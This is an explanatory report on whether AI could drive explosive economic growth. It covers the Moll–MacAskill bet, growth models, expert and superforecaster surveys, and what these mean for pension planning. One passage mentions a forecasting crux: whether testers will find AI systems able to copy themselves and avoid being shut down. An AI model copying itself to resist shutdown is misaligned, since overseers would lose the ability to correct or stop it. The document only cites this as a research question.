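Building data centres could account for much of this even if AI replaced no workers. The spending counts directly as investment, and the figures would look the same whether or not the boom was justified. It could also explain part of the rise in the capital share, because Nordhaus's measure of capital income includes depreciation, the cost of equipment wearing out or going out of date. Suppose companies buy $400 billion of AI chips that last five years. Just to break even, they would need to earn $80 billion a year to replace the chips, which is about 0.27 per cent of a $30 trillion economy and more than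 half of a normal year's rise in the capital share.

The ratio of capital to output is just as easy to misread. A data centre adds to the capital stock when it is finished but adds to output only when customers pay to use it, so idle machines could raise the ratio. *Equations of Motion for an Economy* (2026) measures how much new output each dollar of new capital can produce. In 75 years of American data, electrification, automation, computers and the internet all made capital cheaper for each unit of output, but none made it more capable per dollar. If AI improved that capability by 1 per cent a year, the growth rate would nearly double within about 13 years, the typical lifetime of capital, and the change would appear as an upward curve in the government's annual accounts. Thirteen years is too long to wait for warning of a sudden takeoff, but it would still leave a pension scheme that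 started in 2026 nearly three decades before its first payment.

Building data centres is less likely to produce a positive result on Nordhaus's sixth test than on his others. It does not make a steelworks or an airline produce more from the same labour and equipment, but useful AI should. The test also accounts for what these firms spend on AI, so a productivity gain would mean that they were getting more from the technology than they paid for it.

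A ministry could use these tests without deciding whether a singularity is coming. It could agree now to review its pension scheme if the capital share, after depreciation, rises by more than 0.8 percentage points a year for five years while productivity growth also speeds up in industries that use AI. The review could then consider funding pensions partly from a tax on profits, or from a public fund that owns shares, before wages shrink too far to support them.

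## The 2026 bet on whether US growth will reach 15 per cent

In August 2026 Ben Moll, an economist at the London School of Economics, bet $40,000 that real output per person in the United States would not grow by 15 per cent in any year through 2033. The philosopher William MacAskill staked $10,000 that it would. The bet depends on one published series and has a closing date, whereas Nordhaus's tests require judgement about how to read several slow-moving statistics. The worker who joins a pension scheme at 25 in 2026 will be 32 when the bet ends, with 35 years of contributions still to pay.

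The written terms, *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), give MacAskill the win if, in any quarter up to the end of 2033, real GDP per person is at least 15 per cent above its previous peak, meaning the highest quarterly figure from a year or more earlier. Measuring from a peak excludes recoveries, since an economy that falls from 100 to 85 in a slump and returns to 100 a year later has grown by nearly 18 per cent but is no richer than before the slump. The population figure includes only human beings, even if official statistics come to count AI systems too. Counting them could hide the growth, as it would in Hanson's upload economy, where total output rises a hundredfold while output per worker falls.

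Others joined at the same four-to-one odds. Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen each staked $25,000 on fast growth against $100,000 from Andrew Ho. Smith (2026) reported in *Roundup #88* that the pot had grown from $300,000 to $425,000 by 1 September. The economist Alex Imas had joined Moll's side, and Albanie, Imas's colleague at Google DeepMind, had raised his stake on fast growth. EconoTimes' *AI Economy Roundup Spotlights 15% GDP Per Capita Bet and Growth Outlook* (2026) lists the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel among those who had backed fast growth by November, and Robin Hanson among those who had bet against it. Hanson's bet is compatible with his forecast of an economy that doubles every month, because that forecast depends on uploads, which he does not expect by 2033.

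MacAskill breaks even on average if the chance of a year with 15 per cent growth is 20 per cent. He can therefore think such growth unlikely and still find the bet attractive, so Smith overstates the case in describing people on MacAskill's side as forecasting it. Moll needs to believe only that the chance is below 20 per cent. That figure is approximate, because neither side has put money in escrow and the fast-growth side would collect its winnings only after everyone in the country had become much richer.

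An economy growing at 15 per cent a year doubles in five years. The United States last grew that fast in the early 1940s, when war production put millions of unemployed people to work. With unemployment now around 4 per cent, machines would have to do the extra work.

Several people at AI companies expect US growth to reach 15 per cent. Moll and Imas (2026) collect some of their forecasts in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has said AI could push growth to 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote that the coming decade could see 30 per cent or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s. Moll and Imas read this as growth of 100 per cent a year, though it could also mean a doubling every five years, which would need only 15 per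 cent a year. The highest forecast is in *AI 2040*, a scenario that continues the widely read *AI 2027*, with growth of 50 per cent in 2032 and an average of 100 per cent through 2037. Faster, Please!'s *FP! Week In Review #41* accepted that superintelligence might come soon but found the scenario's economics absurd.

Not everyone at these companies predicts growth as high as 15 per cent. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, argued that US GDP could reach $44 trillion by 2030 under conditions like a singularity, according to EconoTimes' *Clark Says AI Could Lift U.S. GDP to $44 Trillion by 2030* (2026). Reaching that level from about $32 trillion in 2026 would take growth of roughly 8 per cent a year.

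### How growth could explode

Machines still need workers, which prevents explosive growth today. If a country doubles its machines but not its workers, and capital earns a third of income, output rises by only about 26 per cent. Each further machine adds less, so investment alone cannot keep growth high. If machines could also do the workers' jobs, growth could feed on itself, as it does in Nordhaus's model once capital earns nearly all income. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* describes the simplest model of this kind, which economists call the AK model because output equals a constant, A, times the capital stock, K.

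In that model the growth rate is

g = sA − d,

where s is the fraction of output that people invest, A is the yearly output from each dollar of capital, and d is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose people invest a quarter of output and 5 per cent of capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital yields 33 cents of output a year, roughly what it does now, the economy grows by 3.3 per cent. If it yields 80 cents, growth is 15 per cent. Replacing workers is therefore not enough for MacAskill to win. The machines also have to repay their cost quickly.

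Nobody knows whether they will. In Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI*, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu argue that they could, but grant that the computing power needed to replace a worker and the cost of robots are both highly uncertain. A rush to buy chips could also raise their price. Moll and Imas agree with the theory so far. They say it is easy to put innocent-looking numbers into a growth model they teach undergraduates and get explosive growth.

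An explosion of this kind would strain a pension scheme that relies on wages. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh simulated an economy that automates all work within 20 years. In their simulation, growth rises to about 18 per cent a year and wages fall by about 85 per cent, according to Tom Cunningham's compendium, *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Wages fall towards the cost of a machine, much as they fall to the cost of a copy in Hanson's forecast.

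Automating research could speed growth up further. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2019 paper in which Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones found that explosive growth is possible if AI fully automates the production of both goods and ideas. Tom Davidson similarly argues that AI could restore the loop between population and ideas that Kremer described. That loop broke when richer families stopped having more children, but a richer economy can always buy more AI researchers.

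Whether the loop speeds up depends on how much harder ideas become to find. Ord starts from a standard equation for the growth of technology,

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β).

Here A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive they are. The exponent λ is at most one, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β is above zero, because people find the easy ideas first. If the number of human researchers stays fixed, technology therefore grows more slowly than exponentially.

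Now let AI systems do the research, and let A measure how efficiently they use their chips. The number of AI researchers is then the supply of computing power, C, multiplied by A. Putting CA in place of L gives

dA/dt = δC^λ A^(1+λ−β).

If λ is greater than β, the exponent on A is above one and the equation has a singularity. Suppose efficiency starts out improving at a rate of 100 per cent a year and the supply of chips stays fixed. With λ = 0.75 and β = 0.5, efficiency becomes infinite after four years. With λ = 0.75 and β = 1, it reaches 16 times its starting level after four years and its growth rate is falling. The two cases look much the same in the first few months.

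Ord points out that this equation describes AI getting cheaper to run rather than more intelligent, so it may understate what automated research could do. The equation may also overstate the effect, because it allows each round of improvement to take less and less time. Ord adds that growth can be faster than any exponential without reaching infinity, for instance if dA/dt equals A log A. Moll could still lose the bet in that case, because he loses if growth reaches 15 per cent.

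A large gain in AI efficiency does not by itself produce a large gain in GDP. For example, making an AI system twice as efficient does not by itself double the speed of building a house. On the podcast Empiricrafting, the economist Basil Halperin explained that automated research brings explosive growth only if enough of the research can be automated, ideas do not get harder to find too quickly, and discoveries in one industry help others.

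### The links that stay weak

Moll and Imas call themselves extremely bullish on AI and expect its abilities to keep growing explosively. But they think growth above 10 per cent is extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They think double-digit growth needs five things to happen together.

For growth to reach 15 per cent, automation has to be fast and reach the whole economy, including building sites, nurseries and courts as well as software firms. People also have to keep spending heavily on what the machines make. An industry that accounts for 20 per cent of spending and grows by 50 per cent adds 10 percentage points to national growth. If its prices collapse and its share of spending falls to 2 per cent, the same growth adds only one point. Imas expects spending shares to fall in this way. In *What will be scarce?*, published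 in Ghosts of Electricity, he argues that people who can afford all the automated goods they want will spend more on things they value because a person provides them.

The remaining conditions are that there are buyers for the output and firms invest to produce it, that AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the gain, and that AI automates research so thoroughly that technology advances explosively. Finding buyers is not trivial, because if wages collapse, as they do in Korinek and Suh's simulation, owners of capital or governments would have to do most of the buying.

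A list like this can make an outcome look less likely than it is. If each condition had an 80 per cent chance and they were independent, all five would hold about a third of the time. But the conditions are not independent, since AI good enough to automate research would probably also be good enough to automate much else. The five are also not all necessary. In the AK model, growth reaches 15 per cent without any automated research if machines repay their cost quickly enough. Reaching 15 per cent would be harder without the conditions about spending and economy-wide automation, and Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti have tried to measure how much those two matter.

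Jones often begins with a graph of American income per person, which has grown by about 2 per cent a year for 150 years. Electricity, antibiotics, aircraft, computers and the internet all arrived in that time without changing the long-run rate. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) recounts that an ordinary desk now holds about 100 million times the computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, yet the person working at it is nowhere near 100 million times as productive. Perhaps it took all those inventions just to keep growth at 2 per cent, in which case AI may only continue the pattern. But none of them could do research on its own, so the graph is weaker evidence about a machine that can.

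Jones and Tonetti's explanation is that production consists of many tasks that cannot easily substitute for one another. They call the scarce ones weak links, or bottlenecks. If a hospital could make unlimited diagnoses but had no more nurses, the number of nurses would limit how many patients it could treat. They estimate that in American business, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Most of the benefit came from automating more tasks. If firms had stopped doing this in 1950, while the machines they already used kept improving, productivity growth up to 2023 would have been 87 per cent lower.

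These estimates rest on what Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". They asked ChatGPT's research tool which tasks firms had automated each year.

They then ran the model forward. If AI continues the pattern of American business since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5 per cent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy improve as the computer industry has, income becomes infinite around 2060. Even that explosion is slow by AI companies' standards, because it can't happen until machines take over the last weak links. It would still come before the worker in the pension scheme retires, so a ministry cannot use the bottleneck model to assume that nothing will happen.

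The paper's results have also changed. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cited an earlier version, in which the economy was only 4 per cent larger by 2040 and an explosion might not be detectable until after 2100. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) reports that growth reaches 13 per cent by 2040 in the paper's fastest scenario. That would not win MacAskill his bet, but Moll and Imas call double-digit growth extremely unlikely in that period. Bayesian Investor expects growth of at least 30 per cent by 2040, mainly because they think automation will come sooner than Jones is willing to imagine.

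### Half the economy or nine tenths of it

Moll and Imas advise people to guess how rich a country will be before they guess how fast it will grow. Someone who thinks Americans will be twice as rich in 15 years is predicting growth of 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make them ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. The exercise is a good check on careless forecasts, but a believer in explosive growth can reply that a tenfold rise sounds absurd only to people used to an economy where labour is scarce. MacAskill also needs only one year of fast growth to win the bet, not fifteen.

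The same two numbers come out of a simple version of the bottleneck model. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between tasks is one half, so that extra output from one task makes up poorly for a shortage of another. Let y stand for the amount done of each task, and w for the task's weight, meaning its share of today's costs. Output Y is then given by

1/Y = w₁/y₁ + w₂/y₂ + …

and with every y equal to 1 today, Y is 1 as well. Now let machines do tasks with half the total weight for nothing, in unlimited amounts. Those terms fall to zero, the other half stays as it was, and 1/Y is 0.5. Infinite output from half the economy's tasks has only doubled the total. If the free tasks have nine tenths of the weight, 1/Y is 0.1 and output rises tenfold.

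| Weight of the tasks that become free | Output afterwards (today = 1) | Yearly growth if it takes 15 years | Yearly growth if it takes 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2%, about the share of software in US GDP | 1.02 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| 50% | 2 | 4.7% | 14.9% |
| 90% | 10 | 16.6% | 58% |
| 99% | 100 | 36% | 151% |

In the 15-year column, the disagreement is over how much work stays with people. Moll and Imas's baseline is that half of work is automated, while forecasters at AI companies put the share at nine tenths. The 50 per cent row shows the effect of speed. Automating half of work gives growth of 4.7 per cent a year if it takes 15 years, and almost exactly Moll's threshold of 15 per cent if it takes five.

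As more tasks are automated, less additional automation is needed for growth to reach 15 per cent. Today, tasks with about 13 per cent of the weight would have to become free within a year to raise output by that much. Once nine tenths of the weight is already free, another 1.3 per cent of the weight is enough, because the few remaining tasks limit output so heavily. This is why growth in Jones and Tonetti's model stays unremarkable for a long time and then explodes.

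The table understates the case for fast growth because it assumes that people whose tasks become free sit idle instead of moving to the remaining tasks. If half the work becomes free and everyone who did it moves to the other half, each remaining task gets twice the workers and output quadruples, which is 9.7 per cent a year over 15 years. If nine tenths becomes free, output rises a hundredfold. But accountants do not become nurses or electricians in a year, and the new nurses would need wards to work in. Growth therefore depends on how fast people retrain as well as how fast machines improve.

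The elasticity matters just as much. At 0.2, freeing half the weight without moving any workers raises output by only 19 per cent. This matches the gain Conversable Economist reports from one of Jones's illustrations, in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, about half of all inputs. At about 0.6, output almost triples. Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* uses a value near this and finds that growth may exceed 20 per cent a year when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, though the full model also includes investment in chips. Freeing 30 per cent of the weight at that elasticity raises output by 73 per cent, enough for three years of 20 per cent growth before the remaining bottlenecks slow it again. A surge of that length would win the bet, though an economist looking back from 2041 might still call it a one-off.

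### What AI can do and what the economy is doing

As of December 2026, AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and AI writes most of the code at the leading laboratories. In November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude, the company's AI. The hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers, had been open since 1859. The proof was written so that a computer could check every step, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). Progress on paid work has been nearly as fast. The *Remote Labor Index*, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, gives AI agents real freelance projects and measures how often the result is at least as good as a professional's. The best agent at the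 time scored 2.5 per cent. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports a score of 41.3 per cent for its new model.

The American economy looks much more ordinary. Unemployment was 4.0 per cent in November, according to HRD America's *November jobs report shows surprise loss of 6,000 U.S. jobs* (December 2026), though hiring had stalled. In September, Elon Musk put current growth at about 2 per cent and guessed that AI would double it in 2027, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Elon Musk predicts AI will push US GDP growth to 4%* (2026). Spending on AI equipment contributed 1.39 percentage points of growth over the four quarters to September, according to a figure EconoTimes took from Business Today, but this counts money spent on building AI rather than output from using it.

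Moll can accept all of these facts. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis adds almost nothing to GDP, and a lack of mathematics never limited house building. An agent that completes 41 per cent of freelance projects to a professional standard still fails at the other 59 per cent, so clients need someone to identify the failures. Moll and Imas bet against explosive growth even though they cite OpenAI's solution of a famous problem about fluid flow as a sign that the explosion in capabilities has already begun.

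MacAskill can accept them too. If growth comes late, when the last bottlenecks go, one would expect steady employment in 2026 whether a takeoff is seven years away or not coming at all. At Harvard in September, Anthropic's chief economist, Peter McCrory, attributed the missing productivity boom to the cost of reorganising firms, the same cause of delay that More and Kennedy had seen with computers. 赵 (2026) reported in *Anthropic首席经济学家前瞻“AI未来* that McCrory estimates present models, used as people already use them, could add 1.8 percentage points to annual productivity growth. That would bring US growth to nearly 4 per cent, closer to Moll's baseline than to Amodei's forecast.

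The camps do not divide neatly into companies and universities. 冷眸's *AI与我们的经济未来* (2026), a Chinese translation of Jones's latest essay, notes that Jones went on leave from Stanford in June to work for Anthropic. The two sides also disagree when both assume that AI succeeds. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, an earlier debate, Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth at 65 per cent once AI can do most human tasks. The economist Matt Clancy, granting that AI would spread throughout the economy, put it at 10 to 20 per cent. Data on which jobs remain, and how much people spend on them, might settle that disagreement, but better AI will not.

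GDP could also miss much of the change, as people in Silicon Valley have long complained. An older wager, described in Bet On It's *Explosive Growth Bet*, partly guards against this. Matthew Barnett, who thought AI could greatly speed up growth, wins if either world output or world energy consumption rises 30 per cent above its previous yearly peak in any year before 2043. Moll's bet has no second measure, so he could win even if the world felt very different from 2026.

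### Planning for 5 per cent

If Moll wins, a ministry that assumes 2 per cent growth may still be badly wrong.

| Yearly growth | Time to double | Size after 10 years | Size when the worker retires in 2068 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.2 | 2.3 |
| 5% | 14 years | 1.6 | 7.8 |
| 15% | 5 years | 4.0 | 354 |

If growth holds at 5 per cent, the economy of 2068 will be 3.4 times the size the ministry planned for. That is a bigger error than the hyperbolic curve would have caused by the same date, even though steady 5 per cent growth involves no singularity. Moll and Imas give their figure of 4 to 5 per cent only for the next 10 to 15 years. Even so, if growth ran at 5 per cent until 2041 and then fell back to 2 per cent, the economy would stay about 55 per cent larger than forecast for the rest of the worker's life.

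Higher incomes make a pension easier to afford, but pensioners can still fall behind workers. Suppose a scheme pays half the average wage at 67 and then raises the pension only in line with prices. By the time the pensioner is 90, the pension is worth 32 per cent of the average wage if wages grow 2 per cent a year faster than prices, and 16 per cent if they grow 5 per cent faster.

However, wages may not keep up with the economy. If national income grows by 5 per cent a year for 15 years while workers' share of it falls from 60 to 40 per cent, total pay grows by about 2.2 per cent a year and profits more than triple. The tax office would see the rise in profits, but the officials collecting contributions would notice nothing unusual.

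Medical advances could disrupt the scheme without changing GDP much. Jones thinks AI may do more for people through health than through output, and Conversable Economist suggests that several extra decades of healthy life are possible. If the worker lives to 110, the scheme pays out for 43 years instead of 23. The ministry could not tell from the result of the bet whether to expect such long lives.

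Ordinary planning would still be possible with growth of 5 per cent a year. A power station that takes ten years to plan and build would open in an economy 1.6 times today's size, and engineers can allow for that. At 15 per cent, the economy would have quadrupled by the time the station opened, and the original estimate of demand would have been out of date before construction began.

The two futures may be hard to tell apart in their early years. If Musk is right and growth reaches 4 per cent in 2027, it could settle there, or it could double every two years and pass 15 per cent in 2031. A ministry could plan without knowing which will happen by setting the pension as a fixed fraction of national income per person and paying for it from a tax on profits as well as wages. The pension would then rise with the economy at 2, 5 or 15 per cent a year, as long as the state could still collect the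 tax.

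## What economists and forecasters expect, and why they do not converge

Four years before Moll and MacAskill made their bet, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked a much larger group a similar question. It asked for the probability that the world economy would grow by more than 15 per cent in a single year before 2100. This was one of 172 questions in a tournament held from June to October 2022. The participants were 80 experts in subjects such as AI, climate change and pandemics, and 89 superforecasters, people whose past probability forecasts had scored unusually high for accuracy.

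Asterisk Magazine's *Why can't technologists and economists agree on AI?* (2026) recounts that the median superforecaster started at 5 per cent and the median AI expert at 25 per cent. The participants then read one another's reasoning. They could win rewards for correctly predicting the other group's forecasts, which gave them a motive to understand its arguments. By the end, the median superforecaster had dropped to 2.5 per cent, while the median AI expert was still at 25 per cent.

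Neither answer is a reason to abandon the pension scheme. In the earlier example, a pension worth twice its cost stopped being worthwhile only when the probability of a singularity passed one half, and both groups' estimates were well below that even for the whole period to 2100. They would disagree about how much to spend on making the scheme adaptable.

### Two months of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an eight-week project in April and May 2023. The institute asked 22 people to work on a single disagreement, because a tournament with 172 questions leaves little time for each. They considered whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. Eleven participants, nine of them superforecasters, were sceptical about the danger, and eleven experts were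 worried about it. Because the project was about catastrophe, its findings apply to economic growth only by analogy.

Each participant put in between 25 and 100 hours. The median estimate rose from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent among the sceptics and fell from 25 to 20 per cent among the worried participants. Argument does not explain all of this small change. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because of the attention that policymakers and the public had begun to give AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4.

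Each side could summarise the other's case well. Both groups also gave a median chance of roughly 90 per cent that AI would think better than people in nearly all economically relevant fields by 2100. They disagreed about how soon that would transform the world. The worried group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450.

The participants also looked for questions that would be settled before 2030 and would change their minds. One of the best they found was whether testers would discover AI systems able to copy themselves and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer would close only about 5 per cent of the gap between the two sides on average, and AI's near-term economic effects did not look like a strong test either. A ministry that plans to wait until 2030 before choosing between the two views may find that the sides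 still disagree.

### Capable AI, ordinary growth

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked about growth directly. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from AI companies and 25 who work on AI policy), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. They invited 4,866 economists and AI experts to answer questions that took about eight hours, and 147 finished. Only two of the 69 economists came from a list of well-known economists that included Nobel prize winners. The economists who took part were also younger and more often European than those invited, and the researchers reweighted the answers to correct for this.

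Respondents gave probabilities for three descriptions of what AI will be able to do by the end of 2030. AI counts as able to do a task only if it can do it as cheaply and reliably as a person can, but people don't have to be using it for that task.

| Scenario | Examples | Economists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI does half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day; robots unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% | 45.0% | 40.8% |
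| Moderate | AI does almost all such jobs that take five days; driverless taxis go anywhere people can drive | 47.4% | 42.4% | 41.0% |
| Rapid | AI beats people at most mental and physical tasks; robots can help in any home or factory | 14.0% | 12.6% | 18.1% |

The AI experts gave the moderate and rapid scenarios a combined 62 per cent, almost the same as the economists did. Each figure is the estimated chance that a panel of experts would later pick that scenario as the closest match, so progress far beyond the rapid scenario would still count as rapid. The Forecasting Research Institute revised its report on a related panel after readers criticised how it presented answers to a similar question. AI agents already often finish day-long software jobs, so progress in software would have to slow sharply for the scenario in the first row to remain the best match in 2030.

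The next table gives each group's median forecast for the United States, with its median under the rapid scenario in brackets. Growth is the yearly average over the five years before the date. Participation is the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, which was 62.6 per cent at the start of 2025.

| Group | Growth to 2030 | Growth to 2050 | Participation in 2030 | Participation in 2050 |
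|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% (3.3%) | 2.5% (3.5%) | 61% (59%) | 58% (55%) |
| AI experts | 2.5% (3.7%) | 3.0% (5.3%) | 61% (60%) | 60% (54%) |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% (3.7%) | 2.5% (4.0%) | 62% (59%) | 58% (55%) |
| Public | 2.4% (3.5%) | 2.8% (4.5%) | 62% (61%) | 60% (58%) |

No group's median comes near 15 per cent. Even if machines surpass people at most work by 2030, the AI experts expect growth of 5.3 per cent two decades later, and the economists expect less than the 4 per cent that the United States averaged from 1951 to 1973.

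The economists explained that earlier technologies such as electricity, cars and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also cited an ageing population, trade wars, and the years it takes to build power stations and data centres. Some respondents who expected the fastest growth doubted that the question would still make sense. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a shorter account of the survey, some wondered whether output from space would count as American GDP, and others thought the United States might no longer exist.

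A growth forecast of 2.5 per cent a year is still higher than the 1.7 per cent that most official planners typically assume for the long run. By 2068 the economy would be twice its present size at 1.7 per cent and 2.8 times at 2.5 per cent, so a ministry using the lower rate could underestimate it by more than a quarter even if no singularity occurred.

The rapid scenario would not necessarily bankrupt a scheme that relies on wages. In the economists' median forecasts, the economy of 2050 is about 25 per cent larger in that scenario than in their overall forecast, while workers' share of income falls to 45 per cent instead of 50. Total pay would then be about an eighth higher, but fewer people would earn it. Labour force participation falls by 7 percentage points in the rapid scenario and by 2.8 in the slow one. Karger and colleagues attribute the difference to AI and put it at roughly 10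 million jobs.

The institute later asked its respondents a simpler question about what 2030 would be like. Pethokoukis (2026), in *Transformative AI Faces an Untransformed Economy*, reported that about 80 per cent of the economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public surveyed in the spring expected the world at the end of 2030 to look much like that of 2026. As EconoTimes pointed out, this question did not ask for a GDP forecast. The 80 per cent is also a share of respondents and does not imply an 80 per cent chance that they are right, since each of them may be far from sure. The forecast stops at 2030, 38 years before the worker's first pension payment.

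Forecasters who look only a year or two ahead treat AI mainly as a spending boom. Large American banks expect growth to slow from 2.6 per cent in 2026 to between 1.9 and 2.5 per cent in 2027 because growth in AI investment is passing its peak, according to 凤凰网's *华尔街集体预警* (2026). Macroeconomists in Econbrowser's *FT-Booth Survey* (2026) thought a collapse in AI spending was the most likely cause of the next recession, though most did not expect one soon. AI could therefore hurt a pension ministry within a few years through a familiar kind of economic downturn.

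### Whether people disagree about AI or about the economy

Tom Cunningham, who compiled the published forecasts of AI-driven growth, concluded that people disagree mainly about how capable AI will become. Karger and colleagues tested this by dividing the spread in the economists' growth forecasts for 2030 into four parts.

| Source of the spread | Share |
|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
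| Disagreement between economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.3% |

Disagreement about economic effects contributes roughly fifty times as much as disagreement about AI, but both are small compared with the uncertainty each economist acknowledges.

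The result depends partly on how little the economists expect AI to affect growth. Suppose two of them expect growth of 2.5 per cent normally and 3.3 per cent with rapid AI. If one gives rapid AI a 10 per cent chance and the other 30 per cent, their overall forecasts are 2.58 and 2.74 per cent. If both instead expected 15 per cent growth with rapid AI, their forecasts would be 3.75 and 6.25 per cent. So among people who believe that AI could make growth explode, opinions about AI affect forecasts a great deal, and Cunningham may well be right about them.

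The method also counts some disagreement about AI as disagreement about economics. Each scenario combines progress in software with progress in robots, so two people who choose the same one may picture different machines. Karger and colleagues think this had little effect, because respondents who departed from the descriptions mostly assumed the same thing, faster progress in thinking and slower progress in robots. A more serious problem is that the scenarios stop in 2030. Two economists who agree about AI in 2030 may still disagree about AI in 2045, and that disagreement would look like a dispute about the economy in their forecasts for 2050.

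If economists disagree mainly about AI's effects, news of a more capable model should do little to resolve the disagreement. A ministry could learn more from data on which firms use AI and what happens to their output and staff.

### How the forecasts have turned out

Of the 172 questions from 2022, 38 now have results, and the forecasters did badly on AI. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* gives the probabilities they had assigned to four events that later happened.

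| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Its score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

A general speed-up in AI would produce all four results, so they are not independent. If they were, they would have been about 65 times more likely under the experts' forecasts than under the superforecasters', but because they are linked, the experts deserve much less credit than that.

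The experts' record on clean energy is a further reason to doubt their forecasts. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, and the superforecasters expected $4.50, but it cost $7.50. The experts predicted faster progress than the superforecasters in both AI and hydrogen, which made them more accurate about AI but less accurate about hydrogen. Over all the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, one that assumed nothing would change and one that assumed the current trend would continue.

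Later forecasts also underestimated how fast AI would advance. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, cites a survey from December 2024 that asked more than 1,000 AI researchers when AI would solve an open mathematical problem like the Millennium problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. Their median answer was about 2054. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to one of the seven, which its AI had found and a computer had checked. Todd has an interest in this conclusion, having argued in 2025 that AI would advance quickly, but had given such a proof only a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

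The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a case where progress outpaced a forecast even sooner. In spring 2026, the median expert on the institute's long-running panel predicted that by the end of the year AI would complete, with an 80% success rate, software tasks that take a person 3.4 hours. A new model reached 3.1 hours before the survey closed.

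Forecasts of the economy have done better. Todd notes that most forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there has been none. That supports the economists, but their case also relies on slow adoption, and adoption has run slightly ahead of forecasts. Most people on the panel expected AI to assist with 4 per cent of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the figure was 5.7 per cent.

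A few uneventful years are poor evidence of how likely a rare event is. Suppose one forecaster thinks explosive growth has a 1 per cent chance of starting in any given year, and another thinks the chance is 0.1 per cent. The first would give four quiet years a probability of 96 per cent and the second 99.6 per cent, so four quiet years do little to show which forecaster is right. Yet over the 65 years of the pension scheme, their estimates imply a 48 per cent and a 6 per cent chance that explosive growth will start.

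Superforecasters mostly earned the title in contests about geopolitics over short periods, where they learned how often change is slower than people expect. That lesson helps in forecasting hydrogen but would mislead them just before a break in the trend. The institute found no link between accuracy on the resolved questions and beliefs about the risks humanity faces this century, so a government cannot choose between 2.5 and 25 per cent by asking which group has been more accurate so far.

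### Starting beliefs

A sceptic who has debated the question for years argues in Asterisk Magazine that views fail to converge because the arguments on both sides are weak. The sceptic points out that growth explodes under some of the assumptions in Jones and Tonetti's model and stays ordinary under others. Readers have to judge which assumptions are realistic from their general sense of how the world works, which comes from a lifetime of experience, almost none of it about AI.

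Differences in starting belief can persist, and even widen, when both groups respond correctly to the same evidence. Written as odds, the superforecasters' 2.5 per cent is 1 to 39 and the AI experts' 25 per cent is 1 to 3. New evidence multiplies these odds by a factor, which is how many times more likely the evidence is if explosive growth is coming than if it is not. A factor of 3 raises the superforecasters' odds to 3 to 39, or 7 per cent, and the experts' to 3 to 3, or 50 per cent, so the gap between them grows from 22.5 to 43 percentage points. The factor would have to be about 1,000 to bring them close together, at 96 and 99.7 per cent.

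Rosenberg and colleagues found that such starting beliefs underlie the dispute about catastrophe. The sceptics began from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the worried participants from the observation that more intelligent species, such as humans, have often wiped out less intelligent ones. The worried participants were also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps. People in both groups expected to change their minds if their own peers did, which could keep a whole group from changing its view for a long time.

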